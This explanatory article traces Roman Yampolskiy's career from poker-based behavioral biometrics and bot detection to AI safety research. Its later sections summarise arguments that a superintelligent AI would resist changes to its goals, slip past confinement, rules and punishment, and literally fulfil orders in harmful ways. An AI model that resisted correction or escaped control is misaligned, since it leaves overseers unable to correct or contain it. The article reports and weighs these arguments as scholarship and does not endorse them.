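# Roman Yampolskiy: a career from behavioral biometrics to AI safety

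## Who is Roman Yampolskiy, and what posts has he held?

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, in Kentucky. He works on AI safety, research on preventing AI systems from causing harm, and is among the field's most pessimistic public voices. He is best known for his claim that nobody will be able to keep superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, under control indefinitely. His worry starts with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can learn and perform most intellectual tasks about as well as people. He would rather developers build narrow tools, each for a particular problem, than general systems that make their own decisions.

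The press mostly knows Yampolskiy for saying on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024 that there is a 99.9% chance that AI drives humanity extinct within a hundred years. That figure is far above other estimates, and it was still news two years later, when International Business Times UK published *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026). In the notes to a September 2026 podcast interview, The Great Simplification's *Don’t Build Gods*, the producers describe a figure of ninety-nine percent as "an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast". The reasoning seems to be that if control is impossible and somebody builds the AI anyway, there is little chance of a good outcome.

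In October 2025, the University of Louisville described Yampolskiy as an associate professor of computer science in *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), the same title it had used in its interview with him, *Q&A* (2024). The Great Simplification's producers still described him as a tenured member of the Louisville faculty in September 2026, so there is no sign that he has moved.

The evidence for the steps that led there is thinner than the number of online biographies suggests, because Yampolskiy wrote or supplied many of them and several hosts have printed the same sentences. University records independently confirm a few points, and the rest depends on his own account.

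### From Riga to Buffalo

Yampolskiy comes from Riga, in what was then Soviet Latvia. The fullest dated biography, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Roman V. Yampolskiy*, gives his date of birth as 13 August 1979. (The foundation is a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology.) His first American qualification was a two-year associate degree in computer science from Monroe Community College in Rochester, New York, in 2000. He then earned a combined bachelor's and master's degree in computer science from the Rochester Institute of Technology in 2004. The Lifeboat Foundation says he concentrated on mathematics, artificial intelligence and psychology there.

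The institute's catalogue confirms the master's degree and the thesis, Yampolskiy's *Feature Extraction Methods for Character Recognition* (2004), with Leonid Reznik as advisor. In character recognition, a program reads letters from an image. It usually reduces each image to a short list of measurements, called features, rather than comparing raw pixels, and then picks the letter that best fits those measurements, so a poor choice of features can make it fail. The librarians also filed the thesis under fuzzy algorithms, methods in which a thing can belong to a category to some degree rather than only fully or not at all.

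Yampolskiy's early work involved both AI and security, though nothing in it points to an interest in AI catastrophe. In 2003, he was grading student work at Rochester for classes on artificial intelligence, computer networks and security testing, according to the table of courses on his Louisville faculty site, *Roman V. Yampolskiy, Ph.D*.

For his doctorate, Yampolskiy moved to the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York, where he worked under Venu Govindaraju. The choice made sense after a thesis on reading letters, because Govindaraju had made his name in handwriting recognition. The US postal service used a system developed at Buffalo to process some 25 billion letters a year. In January 2004, after ten years as associate director of Buffalo's document-recognition center, Govindaraju became founding director of its Center for Unified Biometrics and Sensors, according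 to his curriculum vitae, *Venu Govindaraju* (Govindaraju, 2023). Biometrics is the recognition of people by measurable traits. It shares many methods with letter recognition, since both involve extracting features from a messy signal and then matching them. Yampolskiy did his doctoral research at the new center.

The US National Science Foundation paid for much of this through a four-year Integrative Graduate Education and Research Traineeship (IGERT), for doctoral students working across disciplines. Yampolskiy lists it among his honors with the dates 2005 to 2008. He was also a teaching assistant each semester from autumn 2005 to spring 2007, on introductory courses with 40 to 160 students.

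The other discipline seems to have been geography. Yampolskiy's list of invited talks includes one from July 2005, at a summer institute on geographic information science in Florence, about using employees' surnames to evaluate an equal opportunities program in England. By October 2006 his subject was what experiments with poker could reveal about behavior and spatial cognition. Both interests appear in the title of his 2008 dissertation, *Intrusion Detection Using Spatial Information and Behavioral Biometrics*, which is part of the research on recognizing computer users by how they act.

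After his dissertation, Yampolskiy was briefly an affiliate academic at University College London's Centre for Advanced Spatial Analysis. (Older biographies garble the name into "University of London, College of London".) The biographies that mention the affiliation don't give its length. His list of talks shows that he spoke on "Biometrics, Poker and DNA" at the University of Southern Mississippi in March 2008 and at Louisville's engineering school on 12 May. These look like job talks, though the list doesn't label them as such. He spoke at the London center on 11 June and had a job in Kentucky by August, so the affiliation lasted a few months at most, unless it continued alongside the new job.

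### The Louisville post

Yampolskiy joined the University of Louisville in August 2008, according to an old profile from SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics. He started as an assistant professor in the department of Computer Engineering and Computer Science, in the university's J. B. Speed School of Engineering. The Lifeboat Foundation says he was promoted to associate professor in July 2014, after six years, which is about when American universities normally decide whether to make an assistant professor permanent. Later biographies describe him as tenured.

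Yampolskiy spent most of his classroom hours teaching beginners to program. The class sizes in his table add up to 725 students in his sections of Introduction to Programming Languages between autumn 2008 and summer 2014. Artificial Intelligence, which he first taught at Louisville in autumn 2010, had 92 students, and Computer Forensics had six. Students' ratings of his courses in those years ranged from 3.73 to 4.67 out of 5, although the top score came from a forensics class of five people.

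Yampolskiy's main teaching awards are his department's student-chosen Professor of the Year (2012), an early-career award from the Kentucky Academy of Science (2013) and the university's Distinguished Teaching Professor award (2015). The last is an award rather than a rank above associate professor, although his profile on bepress, a host of academic profiles, gives it as his present position. The same profile also lists it among his 2015 awards, and the university still called him an associate professor ten years later.

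### The Cyber Security Lab

Yampolskiy also founded the department's Cyber Security Lab, a research group whose work includes digital forensics (recovering and interpreting evidence from computers), cryptography and biometrics. The usual founding date is 2008, the year he arrived, although his own biographies call him the founder without giving a year.

Four courses in the teaching table had exactly one student each: Advanced Biometrics in spring 2010, Advanced Security in autumn 2010, DNA Steganography (hiding messages in DNA sequences) in autumn 2011 and Cryptocurrency in autumn 2012. A one-student course is normally a supervised project, so these titles are probably the best indication of what individual students researched, though Yampolskiy doesn't explicitly tie them to the lab. His talks from the period covered similar subjects. In February 2013, he spoke at an FBI information security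 conference in Louisville on forensics, biometrics and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell human visitors from programs.

It is unclear whether he still runs the lab. *Roman V. Yampolskiy, Ph.D*, the front page of the faculty site, describes him as "the founding and current director". Another version, in circulation by December 2026, says he directed the lab "for a number of years", which implies that he no longer does.

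The faculty site is weak evidence for anything current. It lists *AI Safety and Security*, published in 2018, as his "newest book", but he has published at least two since, the 2024 volume on why AI can't be controlled and a co-written book in 2025. The course table and the list of talks both stop in the summer of 2014, and the honors stop around 2015. The World Economic Forum's *Roman V. Yampolskiy* and the Foresight Institute's *Roman V. Yampolskiy* also list him as current director, but they add no independent support because both use the faculty site's sentence word for word.

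The evidence for the past tense is even weaker, though. A copied encyclopedia entry, *Roman Yampolskiy*, preserves an earlier wording, "founder and as of 2012 director". The newer wording, about "a number of years", is still based on a lab web page consulted in September 2012, which can't show that he later stepped down. An editor seems to have removed the outdated "as of" and accidentally implied that his directorship had ended.

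Some more recent biographies describe him as the lab's current director. *Roman Yampolskiy*, from the television series Closer To Truth, says he founded and directs the lab, and also covers the 2024 book. The Lifeboat Foundation calls him "Founder and Director" in a biography that mentions a CNN appearance of November 2025. At least part of that biography was therefore updated that late, though the job title may be older. The Great Simplification calls him "founding director", which would be true whether or not he still runs the lab, and the university's article of October 2025 doesn't mention the lab. He probably still holds the title, but no recent university source confirms it, and it is unclear how active the lab is.

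### Work outside the university

Alongside his job at Louisville, Yampolskiy has been loosely affiliated with several organizations that study advanced AI or catastrophic risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he has served as a research advisor. He is also a research associate at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, made him a fellow in AI safety.

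Yampolskiy's biographies differ on when he took up two of these roles. In a first-person statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy*, he dates the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute role to 2018 and the Foresight fellowship to 2019, while the bepress profile gives 2015 and 2018. The differences matter little, since these were side roles and he may have counted from different moments, but the three-year gap for the first role is a reason to treat the minor dates in his biographies as approximate.

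The same statement lists funding from the National Science Foundation, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, EA Ventures (a funding project from the effective altruism movement) and the Future of Life Institute itself, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. This mixture of American security agencies and charities worried about human extinction is odd, but natural enough for somebody who came to AI safety from computer security. Yampolskiy also mentions serving on journal editorial boards and on the program committees of AI safety conferences, but doesn't name any.

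## How did the research on behavioral biometrics work?

Behavioral biometrics means recognizing people by how they act, such as how they type, move a mouse or play a game, rather than by a bodily trait such as a fingerprint. Yampolskiy's doctoral research applied it mainly to online poker. A thief with a stolen password can log in to a poker site and gamble with the account owner's money, but probably won't play like the owner.

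Most behavioral biometric systems record what a user does and reduce the record to a list of numbers, called a profile. When somebody later logs in under the same name, the system builds a new profile from that session and measures its distance from the stored one. If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the system accepts the user. If not, it locks the user out or alerts an administrator.

Suppose a player's stored profile has only three numbers. The player folds (gives up the hand) 60% of the time, calls (matches another player's bet) 25% and raises the bet 15%. In a new session, someone folds 58% of the time, calls 27% and raises 15%. A common way to compare the two is Euclidean distance, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each pair of numbers. Here that gives √(0.02² + 0.02² + 0²), or about 0.03. For another session with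 30% folds, 40% calls and 30% raises, the distance from the profile is √(0.30² + 0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.37. With a threshold of 0.10, the system accepts the first session and rejects the second.

The system can let an impostor in, which is a false acceptance, or shut the real user out, which is a false rejection. Raising the threshold makes false acceptances more common and false rejections rarer, so the right setting depends on which mistake is worse.

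The example is a case of verification, which means checking whether a user is the account's owner and takes only one comparison. Identification means working out which of the people on file the user is. This is much harder, because each extra person on file adds another chance of a coincidental match. Yampolskiy thought that people's behavior at a computer was distinctive enough for verification, but not for identification unless the group was extremely small.

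### What other researchers had tried

That judgment comes from Yampolskiy's *Human Computer Interaction Based Intrusion Detection* (2007), which surveys the field and reports his own poker experiment. He divided the existing methods into two groups. One covers how people handle input devices such as keyboards and mice, which depends on muscle habits. The other covers what people do with software, which depends more on strategy, knowledge and skill. He left out methods that infer a user's behavior indirectly, such as from system logs. The table gives the accuracy ranges he collected for verification.

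| Behavior | What the software measures | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | How long each key stays down, gaps between keys, errors | 94.7–100% |
| Mouse use | Speed over different distances and directions | 98.25–100% |
| Touch devices with force feedback | Pressure, speed and route of a stylus | 49.0–79.8% |
| Drawing a simple sketch | Where the user puts each shape | 98.7–100% |
| Typed commands | Which commands, and how often | 66.0–99.0% |
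| Email | Length, timing and recipients of messages | 86.2–90.5% |
| Game strategy | Style of play | 53.0–78.33% |

These figures come from separate experiments on different people, so they are a poor basis for ranking the methods. Still, game strategy was clearly among the weaker ones. Some of the others required a lot from the user or the system. For example, a profile of typed commands could need as many as 15,000 commands. One password scheme in the survey had users mix a cocktail on screen, on the assumption that everyone does it differently.

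Behavior also changes as people learn, so a stored profile goes out of date. Behavioral data can reveal things unrelated to security, too. Yampolskiy warned that typing patterns might expose a physical disability to an employer, and that a leaked poker profile would show opponents a player's weaknesses.

Yampolskiy and his supervisor, Govindaraju, published a longer survey, *Behavioral biometrics: a survey and classification*, in 2008. It divides behavioral biometrics into five classes: authorship, direct interaction with a computer, indirect traces of that interaction, motor skills, and purely behavioral traits such as strategy.

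### Poker play as a signature

The poker experiments used Texas Hold'em, whose rules Yampolskiy and Govindaraju explain in *Game Playing Tactic as a Behavioral Biometric for Human Identification*. Each player gets two private cards. After a round of betting, three shared cards appear (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with more betting after each step.

The profile in the 2007 paper records how often a player takes each of seven actions at each of these four stages. The actions include folding, calling and raising, as well as going all-in, which means betting everything. A sample player named Bob folded 67% of 224 hands before the flop and raised only 4%. But Bob went all-in on 39% of the 33 hands that reached the river. A poker expert can read this directly: Bob is choosy about which hands to play and bold with the ones that survive. (Yampolskiy describes the profile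 as 24 numbers, though seven actions at four stages make 28.)

Bob's figures for the river come from only 33 hands, so luck alone could easily move that 39% by eight or nine points in the next session. This is a basic difficulty with poker profiles, because the late stages of a hand probably reveal a lot about a player's nerve, but most hands end before then.

To test the software, Yampolskiy stored the profiles of 30 players. He compared each one with another profile of the same player and with a profile of somebody else chosen at random, making 60 comparisons. He set the threshold at 75. If the distances are in percentage points, as the sample profile suggests, that is generous, because a session could differ from the stored profile by 14 points on every measurement and still pass. The software wrongly accepted eight impostors and wrongly rejected five genuine players, so it was right in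 47 of the 60 comparisons (78.33%).

Tossing a coin would have been right about half the time, so playing style does carry information about who is playing. With so few comparisons, though, the true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. The error rates also look better on paper than they were. Yampolskiy gives 13.33% for false acceptances and 8.33% for false rejections, but he divides by all 60 comparisons. The usual practice is to divide by the attempts of each kind, and on that basis 27% of impostors got in and the software turned away 17% of genuine players. (He also writes that it positively verified 28 users, which doesn't fit, since five rejections out of 30 leave 25.)

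A real casino would also have many false alarms, because most of its players are honest. If one session in a thousand came from a thief, software with the same error rates would flag about 167 honest sessions for every session by a thief, whether or not it caught the thief. An administrator would need other evidence before freezing anyone's account.

Yampolskiy's 2008 dissertation includes several attempts to improve the method, one of which was to change the measure of distance. Euclidean distance gives a ten-point change in how often Bob folds before the flop the same weight as a ten-point change in how often he goes all-in on the river, even though the folding figure is based on nearly seven times as many hands. According to *Similarity Measure Functions for Strategy-Based Biometrics* (2008), a measure designed around expert knowledge of the game outperformed the standard ones.

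Yampolskiy says that adding spatial, temporal and contextual information about a player's situation greatly improved performance. In poker, the spatial information presumably includes where a player sits, since someone who acts last has seen what everyone else did.

By 2009, when they published *Strategy-based behavioural biometrics*, Yampolskiy and Govindaraju were proposing software that would automatically build a profile of each player, compare it with current play and report large deviations to the administrator. Unlike a password, which is checked only at login, this comparison would continue throughout the game.

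Yampolskiy's faculty site lists two of his books on behavioral biometrics. *Game Strategy: a Novel Behavioral Biometric* came out in 2009, a year after the broader *Computer Security: from Passwords to Behavioral Biometrics*. He also advised the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, on *Behavioural Biometrics*, a briefing for policymakers.

### Copying the profile

The method's obvious weakness is that a bot (a program that acts in place of a human user) could copy a player's profile. In the invented example, the bot could fold 60% of the time, call 25% and raise 15%. Its distance from the stored profile would be zero, so it would pass at any threshold and match the profile more closely than the real player did. Over a long enough session, it could pass by picking actions at random in those proportions, without looking at its cards.

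In 2007, Yampolskiy thought that behavioral systems were fairly hard to fool because an attacker needs intimate knowledge of the victim, but that fabrication "might be very straightforward" for anyone who had it. He therefore wanted operators to encrypt their stored profiles. Encryption protects the profile, but a poker player's opponents can still observe the player's behavior over many hands. He later experimented with mimicry attacks in his dissertation and in *Mimicry attack on strategy-based behavioral biometric*. Keystroke systems are also vulnerable, since some people can learn to imitate another person's typing well enough to get past them.

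Profiles are more useful against a bot that isn't imitating anyone. If a program has its own style of play, a casino can store that style and check for it later, as Yampolskiy and Govindaraju proposed in *Behavioral biometrics for recognition and verification of game bots*. This only helps with bots the casino has encountered before.

### A test hidden in the cards

Yampolskiy and Govindaraju's *Embedded Noninteractive Continuous Bot Detection* (2008) puts a test for unfamiliar bots in the playing cards. Websites already used CAPTCHAs, which typically show distorted text and ask the visitor to type it in, but using them at a poker table would mean stopping the game again and again.

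The poker site deals a player a card and displays its rank and suit as a distorted image. A person can read the image and keep playing, but a bot that misreads it will bet as if it held a different card and will tend to lose money. The player never types an answer and the site never announces a result, so the bot gets no direct feedback to learn from. The site can also distort the shared cards, which continues the test throughout the hand.

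Five volunteers, all keen online poker players, tried the cards. After about 15 minutes of practice they could identify a card in one second with 99% accuracy, and the hardest cards took them a second or two longer. This shows that practiced players can tolerate the distortion, but not that the cards stop bots, because Yampolskiy and Govindaraju report no trial against one. They relied on existing CAPTCHA methods to make the cards hard for bots to read. There was already reason to doubt that this would work, since a card has only 13 possible ranks and four suits, and a 2005 paper by Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues, which they cite, had found that computers beat people at recognizing single characters in such tests.

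They also argued that a bot's owner couldn't pay people to read the cards, because the owner couldn't check the answers. That doesn't seem to follow. If practiced readers are right 99% of the time, the owner can trust them and accept an occasional mistake.

A player could also read the cards and ask a program what to do. The test can at best establish that a human is present, not that a human is making the decisions. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju accepted this limit and doubted that anyone could enforce a rule that players make their own decisions. They were fairly relaxed about such assistance, which they thought could make games more competitive if everyone had access to it. They also expected the test to stop working one day, when machines would perform indistinguishably from people.

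Later work on bot detection has relied more on players' actions than on what they can read. In 2009, Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues proposed passively monitoring players' input for patterns that were hard for bots of the time to reproduce. In *You Are a Game Bot!* (2016), Lee, Woo and colleagues looked for self-similarity, a bot's tendency to repeat its own behavior, partly because methods that learn the behavior of known bots miss new ones.

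Poker sites may now also look at the order of a player's actions. A human who keeps facing the same countermove usually adjusts, but a bot that only copies how often someone takes each action overall would not. The evidence is a 2026 post on the blog of a company called IEMLabs, a weak source for what casinos do. According to the post, a professional who plays 12 tables very consistently can look like a bot.

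Methods for recognizing people from how they play games have also advanced. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* describes a system that identifies chess players from their decisions alone, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Yampolskiy had thought such identification was practical only for very small groups.

### Recognizing avatars

At Louisville, Yampolskiy extended biometrics to avatars, the figures that represent people in virtual worlds such as Second Life. He called the field "artimetrics", short for artificial biometrics. In *Applying biometric principles to avatar recognition*, Gavrilova and Yampolskiy (2010) argued that robots, software agents and avatars were becoming common enough to need identity checks, much as people do.

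Recognizing avatars by their faces could help police in virtual worlds where no central operator can tell them who owns a username, according to press coverage that the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in *Facial Recognition of Avatars*. Police could ask the company behind Second Life who owned an account, but a world run on a peer-to-peer network would have no such company. Schneier was lukewarm, writing, "I suppose this sort of thing might be useful someday." Yampolskiy also told a reporter that businesses could profile avatars for marketing, according to *Virtual people to get ID checks*, a news article reposted by ISPR.

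Existing software built to recognize human faces didn't work well on avatars. In *Evaluation of face recognition algorithms on avatar face datasets* (2011), academic and commercial systems scored between 53.57% and 79.9%. Many avatars don't look human, and even the humanoid ones vary far more in color than people do, so the Louisville group wrote software that used color as a clue. In *Face recognition in the virtual world*, Yampolskiy, Klare and Jain tried to track a person between the real world and a virtual one.

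That last step depends on avatars resembling their owners, but users can give an avatar any face. In Live Science's *Virtual Sleuths to Unmask Online Villains*, Yampolskiy answered that psychological research suggested a strong correspondence between person and persona for at least some users. He described the group's software as experimental. He expected basic systems within a year or two and one that combined appearance with behavior in about five years, but added that researchers usually underestimate how long hard problems will take.

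## How did security research lead to AI safety?

Yampolskiy traces his path to AI safety back to poker bots. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds with Roman Yampolskiy* (July 2018), he said that his work on detecting bots had left him asking, as these programs become more capable, "can we keep up?" That question "naturally" led him to AGI and superintelligence. He also admitted that he had run a few poker bots himself.

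He told much the same story in UofL News' *UofL AI safety expert says artificial superintelligence could harm humanity* (July 2024). He said he had realized that bots were "only going to get better", at a time when the subject had no funding, journals or conferences. In April 2026 he told it again on the interview show Triggernometry. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he first worried about small problems, such as bots colluding to cheat other players. Then the bots improved, and the ability to detect them "was not always keeping up".

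The accounts agree on how Yampolskiy moved from security research to AI safety, but his conclusion has become more definite. In 2018 he was still trying to find out whether anyone could solve the problem of controlling more intelligent systems. By 2026 he was extending the lesson of the poker bots to systems at human level and beyond, and concluding that "there is no safety". These accounts are all recollections, the earliest from almost seven years after his first safety papers, and they may make the path look neater than it was.

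### What the dates show

The publications partly support the story. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju presented a method for recognizing malicious bots in March 2008. In their paper on distorted playing cards that year, they already expected that machines would one day be indistinguishable from human players.

His word "artimetrics" is another hint. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox derive it from "artilect", Hugo de Garis's word for an artificial intellect. De Garis, an AI researcher, predicted in a 2005 book that there would be a war over whether to build godlike machines. If the derivation is right, Yampolskiy knew some of the writing on superintelligence by 2008, while he was still working on poker.

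But Yampolskiy didn't present his first safety papers until October 2011, at a conference in Thessaloniki, and the interviews don't cover the three and a half years in between. The first talk on superintelligence in his faculty site's list of invited talks is "Super AI", which he gave in June 2012 at Singularity University, a California program about fast-moving technologies. The list leaves out ordinary conference papers, so it doesn't show exactly when the change happened.

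In the 2018 interview, he said that most of his tools and ideas for AI safety came from security research, and that people who arrived from philosophy, economics or political science often couldn't see the problem as one in computer science. He gave the example of a developer who releases a safe, friendly system, after which "somebody flips a few bits" and gets the exact opposite. His 2012 paper on AI confinement treats isolating an advanced AI as a computer security problem.

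The move to AI safety also had a practical attraction. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy (2012) expected other scientists to accept work on restricting AI systems fairly readily, because research in neighboring areas of security was "well funded and highly publishable". He was an assistant professor at the time, so funding and publications must have mattered to him.

### The Singularity Institute

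The poker story also leaves out the organization now called MIRI. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it took its present name in 2013. Its early stated mission was to create a self-improving AI that was "Friendly", meaning that its goals were good for people. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates an early version of the institute's *Creating Friendly AI* to April 2001, ten years before Yampolskiy's first safety papers.

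In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, Yampolskiy says he became a MIRI fellow in 2010 and a research advisor in 2012. If so, he had spent time with people who worried about superintelligence before he wrote about it. He is the only source for the 2010 date, however, and his bepress profile instead lists a visiting fellowship in 2015, held jointly at MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a related nonprofit. A biography published in October 2015 by IEET, a technology ethics institute, also calls him a visiting fellow. He may have visited twice.

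The papers are better evidence of the institute's influence than the biographies are. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* Yampolskiy explains Yudkowsky's proposals at length, and his paper with Joshua Fox relies on Yudkowsky for several of its main arguments. Fox was a research associate of the institute, which issued a version of the paper under its own name. The title page lists only the University of Louisville as Yampolskiy's affiliation.

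MIRI also benefited, because it was trying to become more academic. In its *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), its director said it had produced more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined (counting some delayed until 2013). *Three new papers on AI risk* lists eight publications for 2012, two of them by Yampolskiy and Fox. MIRI also profiled Yampolskiy on its blog around July 2013.

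Yampolskiy's role as a research advisor to MIRI has probably ended, but it is unclear when. Business Today's *Interview with Roman Yampolskiy* still described him as a research advisor in May 2017. Some later biographies call him a former advisor, but his faculty page still lists the role. In December 2024, he was not among the four "spotlighted" advisors on MIRI's team page, although the label implies that there were others.

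### Why rules would fail

Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines moral rules or moral judgment. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*, one of the two papers from Thessaloniki, Yampolskiy called attempts to let machines make ethical decisions misguided and proposed a new science of safety engineering instead. Springer published the eight-page paper in the conference volume in 2013. The expanded version with Fox had already appeared online in the philosophy journal *Topoi* in August 2012.

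Yampolskiy and Fox thought that machine ethics had grown quickly without making progress. They complained that most papers in the field argued over which existing school of ethics to install in a machine, whether Kantian, utilitarian or religious, although people had developed all of these for human societies. They also objected that the papers discussed machines at about human level or below, when the dangerous ones would be far above it.

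The obvious way to make a machine behave is to give it rules. The best known are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. The laws repeatedly fail in Asimov's science fiction, but Yampolskiy and Fox didn't treat this as evidence, since the plots depend on those failures.

Their own objection is that nobody can write rules for every situation, and that rules interact in unforeseen ways, which leaves loopholes. Human laws have the same problem, but a superintelligent machine would be better than its makers at finding the loopholes, and it would meet situations unlike any in which they had tested it. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* gives the example of an order to "make all people happy". A machine could carry it out by putting everyone on a daily mixture of drugs, surgically fixing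 a smile on every face, or killing everyone, since there would then be no unhappy people.

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested relying on law instead, so that people needn't care much what robots want as long as the robots respect property and settle disputes in court. Yampolskiy and Fox agreed that this might work while machines were roughly as capable as people. Laws work on people because people fear punishment and gain from cooperating, but a machine much more powerful than the state could escape punishment and would need nothing humans could offer in trade.

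### Why intelligence wouldn't help

Yampolskiy and Fox argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out for itself what is right. They used the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward, and its definition works for any reward. An agent could therefore be as intelligent as possible and care only about something pointless.

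They didn't expect such an agent to change its goal later, either. An agent can foresee that it will achieve less of its goal if it stops pursuing it, so it has a reason to protect the goal. They borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't want to kill people.

Such a machine would be dangerous even if it were only indifferent to people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, which people also need to live, and the more powerful side would win a competition for them. Giving the machine one good goal wouldn't remove the danger, because a machine that cared only about happiness might wire everyone's brain to a source of constant pleasure, sacrificing everything else people value.

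The argument from AIXI is weaker than it looks, though. AIXI is an idealization that no computer can run, and it shows only that a machine can be intelligent without having good values. How often that would happen in practice depends on how people build the machines. Yampolskiy and Fox added that goals favoring human welfare are a tiny part of the space of possible goals. This would be alarming if developers picked goals at random, but they don't. The argument does establish that somebody has to give a machine good values, because intelligence alone won't produce them.

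### Values that survive self-improvement

Yampolskiy and Fox wanted machines that have human-friendly values and provably keep them. This was a change from the 2011 paper, which challenged other scientists to build systems that could prove they were safe. Yampolskiy and Fox based safety on the machine's values because they thought a superintelligence could probably get around any restraint.

Because a machine may redesign itself, Yampolskiy called for a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof that outsiders could check, showing that both it and its next upgrade were safe. Ordinary testing falls well short of this. Suppose each upgrade has an independent 99.9% chance of leaving the machine's values intact. The chance that they survive 1,000 upgrades is 0.999 to the power of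 1,000, or about 37%, and the chance that they survive 3,000 is about 5%.

But Löb's theorem may be an obstacle to the proofs. It applies to any formal system (a set of axioms and rules for proving statements) that is strong enough for arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, and would be useless.

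Suppose an AI is deciding whether to switch on a successor that reasons from the same axioms and takes any action it has proved safe. Ideally, the AI would first prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. But that amounts to trusting the axioms in general, which the theorem rules out. Yampolskiy and Fox were right to write only that the theorem "may" make such proofs impossible, because an AI might still be able to prove narrower claims about a particular successor.

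They found some comfort in the Gandhi argument, which holds that a machine would want to keep whatever values it had. If those values were right, its designers would have a powerful ally. But the machine would also keep the wrong values, so the designers would have to get the first version right.

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) thought that AI safety could improve by borrowing from security experts. (The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is presumably a joke.) But in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2018) wrote that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety has to reduce it to zero. He added that this is unachievable because every security system eventually fails. His security training had given him tools for working on AI safety, but also a reason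 to doubt that they would be enough, and he later came to argue that lasting control of AI is impossible.

In 2012 he and Fox still thought the problem worth attempting, but they wanted limits on research in the meantime. They proposed review boards like those that approve medical experiments. A board would approve narrow projects such as mail sorting, the kind of work Govindaraju was known for. If a project might lead to AGI, the board could supervise it, limit its funding or ban it. They took encouragement from the rules that biologists drew up for genetic engineering in 1975 and largely kept. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy had been much less hopeful about bans, because no world government exists to enforce them and a rogue scientist could ignore them.

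Yampolskiy and Fox also rejected rights for robots. They wanted designers to build machines that feel no pain and have no wish for freedom, which would leave nothing for rights to protect. They worried that, because software is easy to copy, a political system built for humans might not survive giving rights to every copy. But they accepted that an AI modeled on the human mind might suffer, and that some experiments on it would then be wrong.

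### What a machine ethicist could reply

A machine ethicist could answer that safety engineering still needs ethics. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted the machine to serve the whole range of human values at once, but they described those values as inconsistent and different between societies. Somebody must decide what the machine should do when freedom conflicts with safety, or when one culture's values conflict with another's. Even a proof that a machine will keep the values its designers specified can't show that they specified the right ones.

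Even at the Singularity Institute, some researchers wanted to keep machine ethics. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended developing a version fit for superintelligence and suggested starting from ideal preference theories, which roughly define what is good for people as what they would want if they were better informed and reasoned well.

A care robot must decide how to respond when a patient refuses to take medicine. Its designers can't foresee every such case, so some machine ethicists want robots to be capable of moral reasoning. A proof about superintelligence doesn't solve this problem for less advanced machines. Yampolskiy and Fox could reply that a machine may predict people's moral judgments perfectly without caring about them. That is a good reason not to judge a machine by its answers to moral questions, but a machine ethicist can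 accept it and try to build machines that do care.

The subtitle of Yampolskiy's 2011 paper calls machine ethics "a wrong approach", which makes the disagreement sound larger than it was by 2012. In the expanded version, which has a different title, Yampolskiy and Fox ask researchers to supplement philosophy with engineering, and few machine ethicists would oppose that. The hostility was gone by 2014. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of safety proposals by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy published that year, presents machine ethics as a reasonable response to increasingly autonomous machines and adds that AGI will need "even more robust solutions". One of the long-term approaches they favored was value learning, in which an AI works out what people value instead of receiving a list. The milder tone may be Sotala's.

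### Did Yampolskiy coin "AI safety"?

UofL News states that Yampolskiy coined the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication, evidently the Thessaloniki paper. In 2012, he and Fox made a narrower claim, writing of "a new field which we will term 'AI Safety Engineering'". In the next paragraph they mentioned "a common theme in AI safety research" without explaining the shorter phrase, as if it were already familiar.

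The term "AI safety engineering" seems to be Yampolskiy's, and MIRI (2014) also used it. Later descriptions have blurred the distinction between it and "AI safety". For example, the notes to a 2021 interview on Podcast Addict credit Yampolskiy with establishing "AI Safety Engineering, also known simply as AI Safety", treating the name of one approach as the name of the whole field.

The university gives no evidence for the shorter phrase, and a single earlier use in print would refute the claim. An earlier use seems likely, because the phrase is an obvious pairing of two common words and people had been writing about the subject for years.

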